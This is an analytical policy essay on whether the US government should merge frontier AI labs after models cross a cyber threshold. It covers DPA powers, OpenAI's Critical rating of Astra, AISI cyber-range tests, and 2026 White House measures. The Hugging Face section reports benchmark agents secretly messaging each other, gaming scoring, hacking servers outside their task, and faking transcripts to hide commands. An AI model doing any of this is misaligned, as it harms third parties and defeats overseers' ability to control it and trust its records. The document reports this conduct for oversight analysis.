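Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. These provisions were due to lapse on September 30, 2026, but Congress extended them to December 11 in a stopgap funding law. The Senate passed the law 90–6 in August, the House passed it 370–48 on September 1, and Trump signed it the next day, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The provisions were therefore in force when Trump invoked the act for petroleum, and still on December 5, with six days left. Without another extension, the president would lose priority orders, allocation, Title III financing and the power to demand reports. Section 708 is permanent, so a merger or pause by consent would remain possible.

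A plan that relies on the DPA at some unknown future date depends on Congress continuing to renew it with the same powers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would change those powers. Its sponsors introduced it on February 25, the day after Hegseth's threat, and a House committee approved an amended version in April. Under the bill, the president could control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That control could last for one year, plus up to 180 days if he reported to Congress that he needed more time.

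The bill would also remove two words from Title I, so the president could give only orders he considered "necessary", not those he considered merely "appropriate". But it would help the government by letting agencies waive their own regulations to buy critical technologies faster. An agency might use such a waiver to remove a lab's right to reject an order for a model it does not sell. If the limits on civilian distribution applied to compute, the government could ration it for about 18 months at most. That might be long enough to get through an emergency or for Congress to write a takeover law, but a lasting merger would need that law.

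## Judging whether AI models crossed a cyber threshold in 2026

Under any law, a takeover would first require someone to determine that a model had crossed the threshold. In 2026, companies and governments had to make this kind of judgment about hacking. OpenAI concluded in September that one of its models had reached the most dangerous level in the company's own rules, and British government testers supported that conclusion in December. By then, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into a real company's systems.

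### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for abilities that could lead to severe harm. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of these things without human help:

- find previously unknown flaws, known as zero-days, and build working attacks on them "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems"
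- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal

A hardened system is one whose owners have closed off the easy ways in. A model reaches the High level if it can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. The line between the levels therefore depends partly on how hardened a target must be, which the framework doesn't specify how to measure. The terms "many" and "novel" are also open to interpretation.

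If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has to halt its further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls adequate for that level. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has reached it. The group starts with automated tests that have preset scores, can ask experts to investigate further, and then uses what the framework calls "holistic judgment". The company's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outsiders may give opinions but have no vote. OpenAI can relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, as long as OpenAI announces the change and stays more careful than the rival.

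### Claude Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. In April it tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release. The main range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish them.

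AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems there, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

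AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The test ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company.

A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026). With only ten attempts, two equally good models could easily score three and six. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress, because no model had finished that range before.

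Skeptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI, a research organization, summarized one of their arguments, which was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. AISI's results support the comparison. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and did slightly better than Mythos on expert-level tasks, passing 71.4 percent to Mythos's 68.6 percent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence, since the public does not necessarily get a model in the form that AISI tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June. A government that had treated Mythos as the trigger in April would soon have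 had to explain why GPT-5.5 was different.

### OpenAI's finding on Astra

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, concluded that the model had reached the Critical level. Astra was the first model OpenAI had classified as Critical.

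Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that could run commands on a computer when its browser opened a particular file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

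Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, gave a more mixed account in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The report describes 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34, but neither solved any in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two accounts may be compatible, because nobody has defined how hardened a target must be to count. But an official who read only Irregular's report could reasonably have concluded that Astra fell short of Critical.

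Astra's rating had modest consequences. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, then judged its new safeguards sufficient and prepared to launch. This was consistent with the framework, which requires a halt only until the safeguards are ready, but OpenAI also decided whether they were ready.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It imitates a company that does sensitive research, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. AISI did not plant a route into it. The models started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login details for it, and they had to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI told them only the objective, which is close to the wording of OpenAI's second condition.

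AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the results on December 1. The table also includes figures from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
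| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These scores are unlikely to be luck. A model that succeeded three times in four on average would have about a 3 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's view that both models were at the Critical level.

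*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favored the models. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most real companies' networks. AISI had also misconfigured the router, so the models could fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines that faced outward. They still had to defeat the systems they reached, but nobody knows how many runs would have succeeded without the error.

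AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. This is the right test for the risk that a foreign state will steal the weights, because a thief could probably remove the safeguards, but it exaggerates the risk from paying customers. A law that set a threshold would have to specify whether it meant models with or without safeguards.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, provides a different kind of evidence. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened.

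On July 8, OpenAI began running a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task by themselves. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Faults in the benchmark made some tasks impossible, and many of the agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, where about 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

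Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the codes that ExploitGym accepts as proof of success. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained the codes, which it did not do. On July 10, one agent found working login details for Hugging Face on the internet. The next day, agents uploaded malicious datasets and ran their own commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part, although they often recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring system worked, and were less interested in stealing answers. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

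OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical at the time of the attack, so a trigger set at that level would not have gone off beforehand. The agents ran on several models, mainly an unreleased internal one. Another was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High and which later failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Astra was not used.

The attack also shows that ability is only part of the danger. OpenAI later simulated the situation to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when its task was too hard. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra is a much better hacker, so it counts as more dangerous under a capability threshold, but Sol was more likely to attack systems it hadn't been asked to attack. A government worried about criminals and spies would care more about the capability ranking. If it were worried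 about losing control of the models, it would also have to measure how they behave.

The attack is useful evidence because it showed what the agents would do to a real target outside a laboratory. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called it a warning shot. But the attack gives no success rate, and because it involved hundreds of agents and several models, it does not show what any one agent or model could have done alone. Finding out what had happened also took time. The researchers agreed on terms with OpenAI on July 29 and published on August 26, more than six weeks after the attack ended.

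### Why the evidence is hard to read

A test can make a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI's framework treats the result of any one test as a lower bound on a model's ability, because better tools and methods may get more out of the same model later. Letting a model use more tokens, the units of text it reads and writes, can also improve its results. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that on AISI's test The Last Ones, older models stopped improving early, while the newest ones improved steeply after the first million tokens. In April, Mythos was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so a tester with a much smaller token budget could have judged it to be below the threshold.

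Tests can also miss a capability by making too few attempts. If a model succeeds in one attack out of ten, a tester who runs it ten times has a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing only failures, while a criminal who runs it 50 times has a 99.5 percent chance of at least one success. Testing agents one at a time could also have missed much of what happened in July, since Wijk and colleagues think the agents achieved things together that even long-running agents probably could not have achieved alone.

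Cyber ranges without defenders make a model look more dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra typically spent almost two days inside Zero Energy, and a good security team might have noticed it. But attackers can try many companies and only need to find one that isn't paying attention. The test is therefore a better guide to the danger for a typical company than for a power grid or an intelligence agency.

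A model may also behave differently when tested, and OpenAI's framework suggests allowing for this by assuming the model is as capable as it could plausibly be, given its results.

Evaluators also depend on what the lab gives them. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed to the seven questions that the Hugging Face investigation covered. It allowed the researchers six days on its premises and could remove any non-public information except the terms of the engagement. The researchers could not run the main model involved, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems was outside their remit. They praised OpenAI for its openness and thought it had disclosed any removals that were important to their conclusions. But they admitted that, while drafting, they had considered that their report might discourage other labs from inviting investigators. METR wants future investigators to be able to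 run every model involved, see complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder.

Even complete transcripts would need checking, because some of the agents learned to make the record show one command while they ran another. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained such fakes. The researchers could not rule out having missed better fakes than the small trials they found.

AISI needed OpenAI's cooperation to test GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off before release. AISI's December report covered models from only one lab, though the institute expects to test others. This is a serious gap for a plan to merge five labs, because officials would not know whether the other four had models at the same level.

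### False alarms and missed dangers

An example with invented numbers shows how far errors in a test can mislead a government. Suppose that 20 percent of the models it tests are truly dangerous. The test catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. With 100 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 16 | 4 | 20 |
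| Safe | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Eight of the 24 flags, or one in three, are false. That share rises as dangerous models become rarer. If only 2 percent of models were dangerous, 86 percent of the flags would be false. A government that starts testing early, when few models are dangerous, should therefore expect most of its first flags to be false.

Repeated testing makes a false trigger likely. If a test wrongly flags 10 percent of safe models and its errors are independent, then when five labs each submit two safe models, the chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If one flag were enough to start a merger, the government would probably merge the labs by mistake before any of them had built a dangerous model.

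But the harm from missing a dangerous model (M) might be much greater than the harm from an unnecessary takeover (F). Assume that a timely takeover prevents all of M and that a justified takeover does no harm. A flagged model has a two-in-three chance of being dangerous, so the expected harm is ⅔M if the government leaves it alone and ⅓F if it takes over. The government should therefore act if M is more than half of F. A cleared model still has a 4-in-76 chance of being dangerous, so the same reasoning favors a takeover if M is more than 18 times F.

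The test is therefore useful only between those two ratios. Someone who thinks a miss could be a thousand times worse than a false alarm would want to merge the labs whatever the test showed, and has little reason to wait for a threshold. Someone who fears a needless concentration of power more than twice as much as a missed danger would not act on a single flag. Late consolidation appeals to people whose ratios are in between. A person's ratio depends partly on what they expect a merged project to do, since a takeover prompted by a false alarm could itself end in catastrophe.

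A government could require two tests to agree before it acts. If the tests' errors were independent, the pair would wrongly flag only 1 percent of safe models, and the chance of a false trigger in ten rounds of testing would fall from 65 percent to about 10 percent. But the pair would catch only 64 percent of dangerous models, compared with 80 percent for a single test. Real tests tend to share weaknesses. Two cyber ranges without defenders could both exaggerate the danger of the same model, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

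It makes more sense to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A single warning sign could lead to a short pause or tighter security, which a government can easily reverse, while a merger would require several kinds of evidence. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale. It restricted work on Astra as soon as it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, then spent another 25 days deciding whether it had. This approach works only if it is safe to wait for more evidence.

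### Who should decide

The labs know the most about their models and can reach a finding soonest. OpenAI gave its own model the worst rating, which is some reason to trust the company. But OpenAI controlled the delay that followed, so the rating is weak evidence of what a lab would report if the result could end its independence. Labs may also have reason to exaggerate the danger, as skeptics suspected Anthropic of doing, because it makes their models seem more impressive. Hired evaluators such as Irregular bring outside expertise, but the labs still decide which models they see.

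A government institute with its own staff and cyber ranges comes closest to an independent judge. AISI published results that its own tests had not led it to expect, along with many reasons to doubt them. To judge whether a model had crossed the threshold in a takeover law, an American equivalent would need the legal right to choose its own methods and to test every frontier lab's models, including unreleased ones.

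Technical experts can estimate how likely it is that a model can break into a hardened network, but they have no special authority on how much worse missing a dangerous model would be than a needless takeover. That is a political question for an elected official or Congress. There is therefore a good case for requiring the institute to publish its finding and its estimate of the test's errors before an official could act. This would make it harder for a president to declare a threshold crossed because a takeover suited him, an abuse of emergency powers that Justice Jackson worried about.

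The main objection is that officials would pressure the institute once so much depended on its findings. Its staff might also hesitate to report a danger if they disliked what the government would do about it. Fixed terms for its leaders and a duty to publish dissenting views would help, though probably not enough in a crisis.

Dividing the work also takes time. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on November 13 and published its results on December 1, about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. If a takeover had to wait for a published finding, AISI would need to work faster, or someone would need the power to delay the release until AISI had finished.

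## What the US government did as models grew dangerous

Between April and December 2026, while companies and British officials measured how well AI models could hack, the US government set up a testing program, collected promises from the leading labs and discussed buying shares in them. It did not merge any labs. This period is the closest so far to a real test of whether dangerous models push a government toward consolidation.

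### The order on vetting new models

In early May, a few weeks after Anthropic withheld Mythos, the White House was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models before release. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, one option was a formal government review, but some officials wanted only early access, with no power to block releases. The Commerce Department had just signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The White House was also drafting guidance to let agencies use new Anthropic models, although the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk two months earlier. The labs cooperated, partly to avoid "more draconian steps".

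Some officials had publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new medicines. By May, the draft order had already ruled that out, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. President Trump was due to sign a version on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". His former AI czar David Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly called him before the postponement (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order he signed on June 2 cut the government's maximum review period from 90 days to 30.

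Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can then ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, whom the two sides choose together. Participation is voluntary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the section does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

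The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency had 60 days to design the framework. The Treasury would also lead a clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators could coordinate finding software flaws and releasing patches, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The administration was therefore treating the models partly as a defensive tool, which gave it a reason to want them in use.

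Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes how much lasting administrative structure it creates. The order bases a federal threshold on what a model can do, as measured by tests the government runs itself. This was a significant change from Biden's order, which used training compute as its trigger. Because the tests are classified, a lab cannot easily train its model to score just below the threshold. But outsiders cannot check the threshold, and a judge reviewing a takeover would have trouble relying on it.

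Crossing the threshold has mild consequences. A lab gets the label only if it asks for an assessment, and it can still release its model afterward. The time limit is also tight. OpenAI took 25 days to decide that Astra had reached the Critical level, so officials who started from scratch and took as long would have only a few days left to act on a similar finding. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called the order a step in the right direction but told CGTN (2026) that the government also needed the power to block releases that posed an unacceptable risk to national security.

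### The security agencies and the August measures

Later in the same week or early in the next, Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI. 

A memorandum from President Trump told the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Closer contact could give officials earlier warning of a dangerous model. But the memorandum's main purpose was to speed up the agencies' own use of AI, which makes the government more dependent on the labs as suppliers.

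The Pentagon had already reached agreements in May with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX but not Anthropic, to run their AI on its classified networks.

The administration finalized its testing framework in early August (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), about three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The White House went over the framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on August 3 and 4, according to a commentator's blog post (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, called the safety measures secret and reported that lawmakers were attacking the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

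Keeping some of this secret makes sense, since a published test of hacking ability could help hackers. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the measures would have stopped the July attack. Congress cannot easily base a takeover law on a threshold it has not seen, and a lab that disagreed with its rating would have little evidence to cite in public.

### The September accord

By late September, five weeks before the midterm elections, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had hacked other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

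On September 29, Trump and the heads of the leading labs announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that promises "four layers of controls and auditing". The companies agreed to have independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to keep AI tools from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. Basu reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The accord briefly mentions future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for stricter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

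Amazon and Microsoft, which rent computing power to AI labs, were not among the six signatories. The accord calls for each company to monitor itself more carefully, which could reduce the risk from each lab. It does little about the race between them, since it does not provide for pooling compute or sharing model weights, and does not oblige one lab to stop if another reports a danger.

Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety. In October, a White House task force adopted its charter and started a 120-day period, ending around February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control and accountability of the models (Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

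The task force, now called the Super Intelligence Force, met the six signatories on December 3 and agreed on dates. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The companies promised the following, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | An internal team to monitor model safety |
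| December 31, 2026 | An external auditor under contract |
| December 31, 2026 | A published plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | A meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance, as an aim |

The auditors have no binding deadline to finish their work, and the companies choose and hire them. The government has announced no penalty for missing a deadline. Still, a public promise can have unintended legal effects. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check them against what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. After the Democrats' large gains in November, the firm expects more congressional investigations in 2027. A company that promised an audit and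 did not get one might have to explain why under oath.

### A bill on the Pentagon's suppliers

In October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would require Pentagon AI contractors with deals worth $100 million or more to report who has access to their model weights, how they protect their models, and any past episodes in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. They would have 72 hours after discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior by a model (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was accurate and complete.

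The senators say the bill is meant to protect military systems and stop insider threats, and it gives the Pentagon no new power to seize or merge anything. Officials planning a takeover would still want much of the information it requires, especially the list of people with access to the weights. But the deadlines suit investigation better than emergency action. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two days, so a 72-hour report on a similar attack could arrive after it had ended. A lab could also escape the duties by doing less business with the Pentagon, and the Pentagon would have 180 days after enactment to write the rules.

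### Talks about public ownership

Washington debated public ownership of the labs separately from safety, mainly as a way to share the wealth from AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had privately suggested a government stake to officials before the idea became public, and in April he proposed a public fund that would give citizens a share in AI's growth. On June 2, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a much larger plan, a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The companies would pay in shares to a public fund, which would give Americans votes, board seats and dividends. Three days later, Trump said the government might take stakes too, telling reporters, "It would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

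Trump planned to discuss the idea with "12 or 15 executives" from the industry. In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government a 5 percent stake, then worth about $42.6 billion. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) described the talks as Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies. The accusation has some basis, since OpenAI was reportedly trying to ease political pressure, but Altman's earlier interest suggests that the company also saw advantages in the idea.

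The government had already taken stakes in many companies by then. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted about 20 such companies in June, and the number had reached 40 by November. In the best-known case, in August 2025, the government acquired 433 million Intel shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, and became its largest shareholder. Much of the $8.9 billion price came from grants it had already promised Intel but not yet paid. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) argues that these purchases are bids for control rather than rescues, and that the government has no plan for selling the shares. In 1918, by contrast, Congress limited how long the government could keep the railroads.

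### What a stake would and would not give the government

A shareholder with 5 percent of a company receives 5 percent of any dividend and gains when the share price rises. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in September, the stake it had offered would be worth $70 billion, about $27 billion more than in July. Dividends might take much longer, since OpenAI's documents projected total losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029.

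Small stakes in the labs would not give the government control of them. If it held 5 percent of the votes in each of the five frontier labs, the other shareholders could outvote it 19 to 1, and its votes at one lab would not count at another. A government director on OpenAI's board would owe a duty to OpenAI and could not simply send OpenAI's compute to Google. To get a small say over the labs inside Google and Meta, the government would also have to buy into advertising businesses worth trillions of dollars.

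Some government stakes carry special rights, such as the "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the government veto certain decisions. The Trump administration has used it to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. If the government held a similar veto at each of the five labs, it could block all their training runs on the same day when models reached a dangerous threshold. That would be the closest a small stake could come to consolidation, but the government could not use a veto to make the labs share their weights or put their researchers to work on one project.

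Sanders's plan goes much further. A fund with half the shares in every large AI company would need very few allies to win a vote, and because it would own half of each competitor, it would have less reason to want them to race. But half the shares may not carry half the votes. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a special class of stock with ten votes a share. The companies would also argue in court that a 50 percent tax on a few firms was a seizure of property, for which the Constitution requires payment.

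Ownership could even make the government slower to act on a danger. If blocking a model cut OpenAI's value by a fifth, a 5 percent stake worth $70 billion would lose $14 billion, a small sum in the federal budget. A 50 percent stake would lose $140 billion, and voters would notice the loss if the fund was paying dividends to every citizen.

### The arguments for and against public ownership

Spencer Ackerman argues for a full takeover of the AI companies. His October column led some readers to think he wanted to bail them out, and one pointed to the large sums France paid owners when it nationalized industries in the 1980s. Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing. He regards the matter as one of sovereignty. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, yet a handful of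 executives were deciding whether to take that risk. Ackerman does not know whether such forecasts are sincere or meant to attract investors. The public cannot see inside the labs to find out, which he considers another reason to take them over.

The best part of this argument is that if the people building a technology say it might kill everyone, it is reasonable to want elected officials to decide whether they continue. That holds even if AI is less dangerous than Hubinger thinks. It is less clear that the state must own the labs to make that decision, since a licensing law could be enough. Ackerman's suggestion of using the Defense Production Act also has serious legal problems, because the act does not clearly let the president transfer a company's shares, and the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking them without compensation.

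Adam Thierer of R Street opposes government ownership of AI companies, whether full or partial. He describes competition as a process of discovery in which firms try different ideas without knowing which will work. If the government owned shares, officials would have to choose which firms and methods to support, and companies would focus on pleasing those officials. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed that a regulator responsible for an industry's performance tends to confuse the public interest with that of the existing companies. Kahn later ran the federal board that set airline fares and routes, decided it could not be fixed, and helped abolish it.

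Thierer's other main worry is speech. Since AI models answer questions for millions of people, a government with a stake in them could press for answers it liked. The U.S. Steel case partly supports him, because the administration used its special share to save jobs at one plant, an ordinary political aim. He prefers to address fears about AI with broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

His argument is strong against stakes meant to share wealth, since taxes can do that without giving officials influence over the models. It is less convincing against a narrow power to step in at a threshold. Competition helps society discover which products work because society can recover from most failures, but supporters of late consolidation worry about failures it could not recover from. Ackerman and Thierer also differ over whom to trust, though neither has much confidence in the people who would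 run a merged project under the current president. Sacks shares Thierer's concern and warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, told fellow executives that they would be nationalized if they kept boasting about replacing workers.

### Soft nationalization in practice

In their 2024 forecast of soft nationalization, Cheng and Katzke treated a full government takeover as a last resort. They listed 13 sets of tools, each ranging from ordinary regulation to near-total control, and expected officials to combine them to suit the problem. They also thought the government would not slow American AI development unless rivals such as China agreed to do the same.

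The events of 2026 match the general direction of the forecast. After spending its first year undoing Biden's AI safety measures, the administration ended up testing models before release. The table compares some of the tools in the forecast with what happened.

| Tool | What happened by early December 2026 | Could a lab refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and audits | Early access for the government and promises to hire auditors | Yes |
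| A government role in management | Trump considered a safety board; the labs promised committees of their own boards | Yes |
| Contracts | Pentagon agreements with eight companies | Yes, if it gave up the business |
| Limits on developing models | No licensing under the June order | Not applicable |
| Limits on customers | Export controls that shut down two Anthropic models | No |
| Security rules | A proposed reporting duty for large Pentagon contractors | Not yet law |
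| Ownership | Talks about stakes and OpenAI's reported offer | Yes |

A reader of Cheng and Katzke's essay objected that contracts and monitoring are too weak to count as nationalization of any kind, since the government regulates most industries more heavily than that. Cheng and Katzke agreed that the term fits those tools poorly. By that standard, most of what happened in 2026 was cooperation from which the labs could have withdrawn.

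The exceptions were the Pentagon's supply-chain designation and the export controls, both strong measures that officials took quickly. Officials used them against only one company, Anthropic, in one case over contract terms, while the policies that applied to all the labs were voluntary. Cheng and Katzke had expected control to tighten across the industry.

Their essay also includes an invented case that resembles late consolidation. In 2035 a biotech startup's AI makes it easy to design deadly viruses. The government buys the company, moves its staff into a federal agency and bans similar private research. So although the essay treats a takeover of the industry as unlikely, it describes how a capability threshold could lead to one when the company is small and the danger is obvious. Today's frontier labs are worth hundreds or thousands of times as much as a typical startup.

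### Why no merger followed

One reading is that models crossed dangerous thresholds and late consolidation failed. OpenAI rated Astra at the highest level on its danger scale, British tests supported the rating, and hundreds of agents attacked a real company. The US government responded with a document that each lab could ignore. On this reading, the same thing will happen at the next threshold, because the industry can talk the government out of strong measures. The White House did weaken its vetting order after technology leaders objected. The industry also has money to spend on politics. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025.

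The evidence supports part of this reading. It counts against Aschenbrenner's forecast, although his dates run to 2028. It is weaker evidence against late consolidation as a policy, because the government never adopted that policy. No law or order had set a level of hacking ability that would trigger a merger. Still, the months from April to December are a good reason to doubt that officials will improvise such a policy in an emergency.

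A second reading is that measures short of a merger were enough. The labs gave the government access to their models, Anthropic held Mythos back without an order, and OpenAI delayed Astra while it improved its safeguards. A merger would have been expensive and might have disrupted work on defenses. Supporters can also point out that no AI catastrophe occurred.

But that fact is weak evidence. If the risk of catastrophe were 10 percent a year, eight months would pass without one about 93 percent of the time. At 30 percent a year, they would do so about 79 percent of the time. The new controls also came too late to explain the outcome. The government finalized its framework after the July attack, and the labs' first deadlines under the accord fall on December 31.

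On the third reading, models have not yet reached the threshold that matters. Their skill at hacking is dangerous, but the danger is familiar and companies can patch software. The White House took a similar position in December, when it said that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Some of the forecasters Anderson-Samways and Delaney consulted also expected officials to care more about later systems. A merger might make sense only when a model can do most of a lab's research or help an amateur build a biological weapon.

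This may be right, but it is easy to misuse. Before 2026, an AI's ability to break into defended networks unaided was a standard example of a dangerous threshold. If supporters of late consolidation move the threshold each time a model reaches it, no event can count against the plan, and the labs will keep competing with ever more dangerous models. The way to avoid this is to name the next threshold now, along with the test that would detect it and the official who would have to respond. The task force's report on AI risk, due in early 2027, would be an obvious place to do so.

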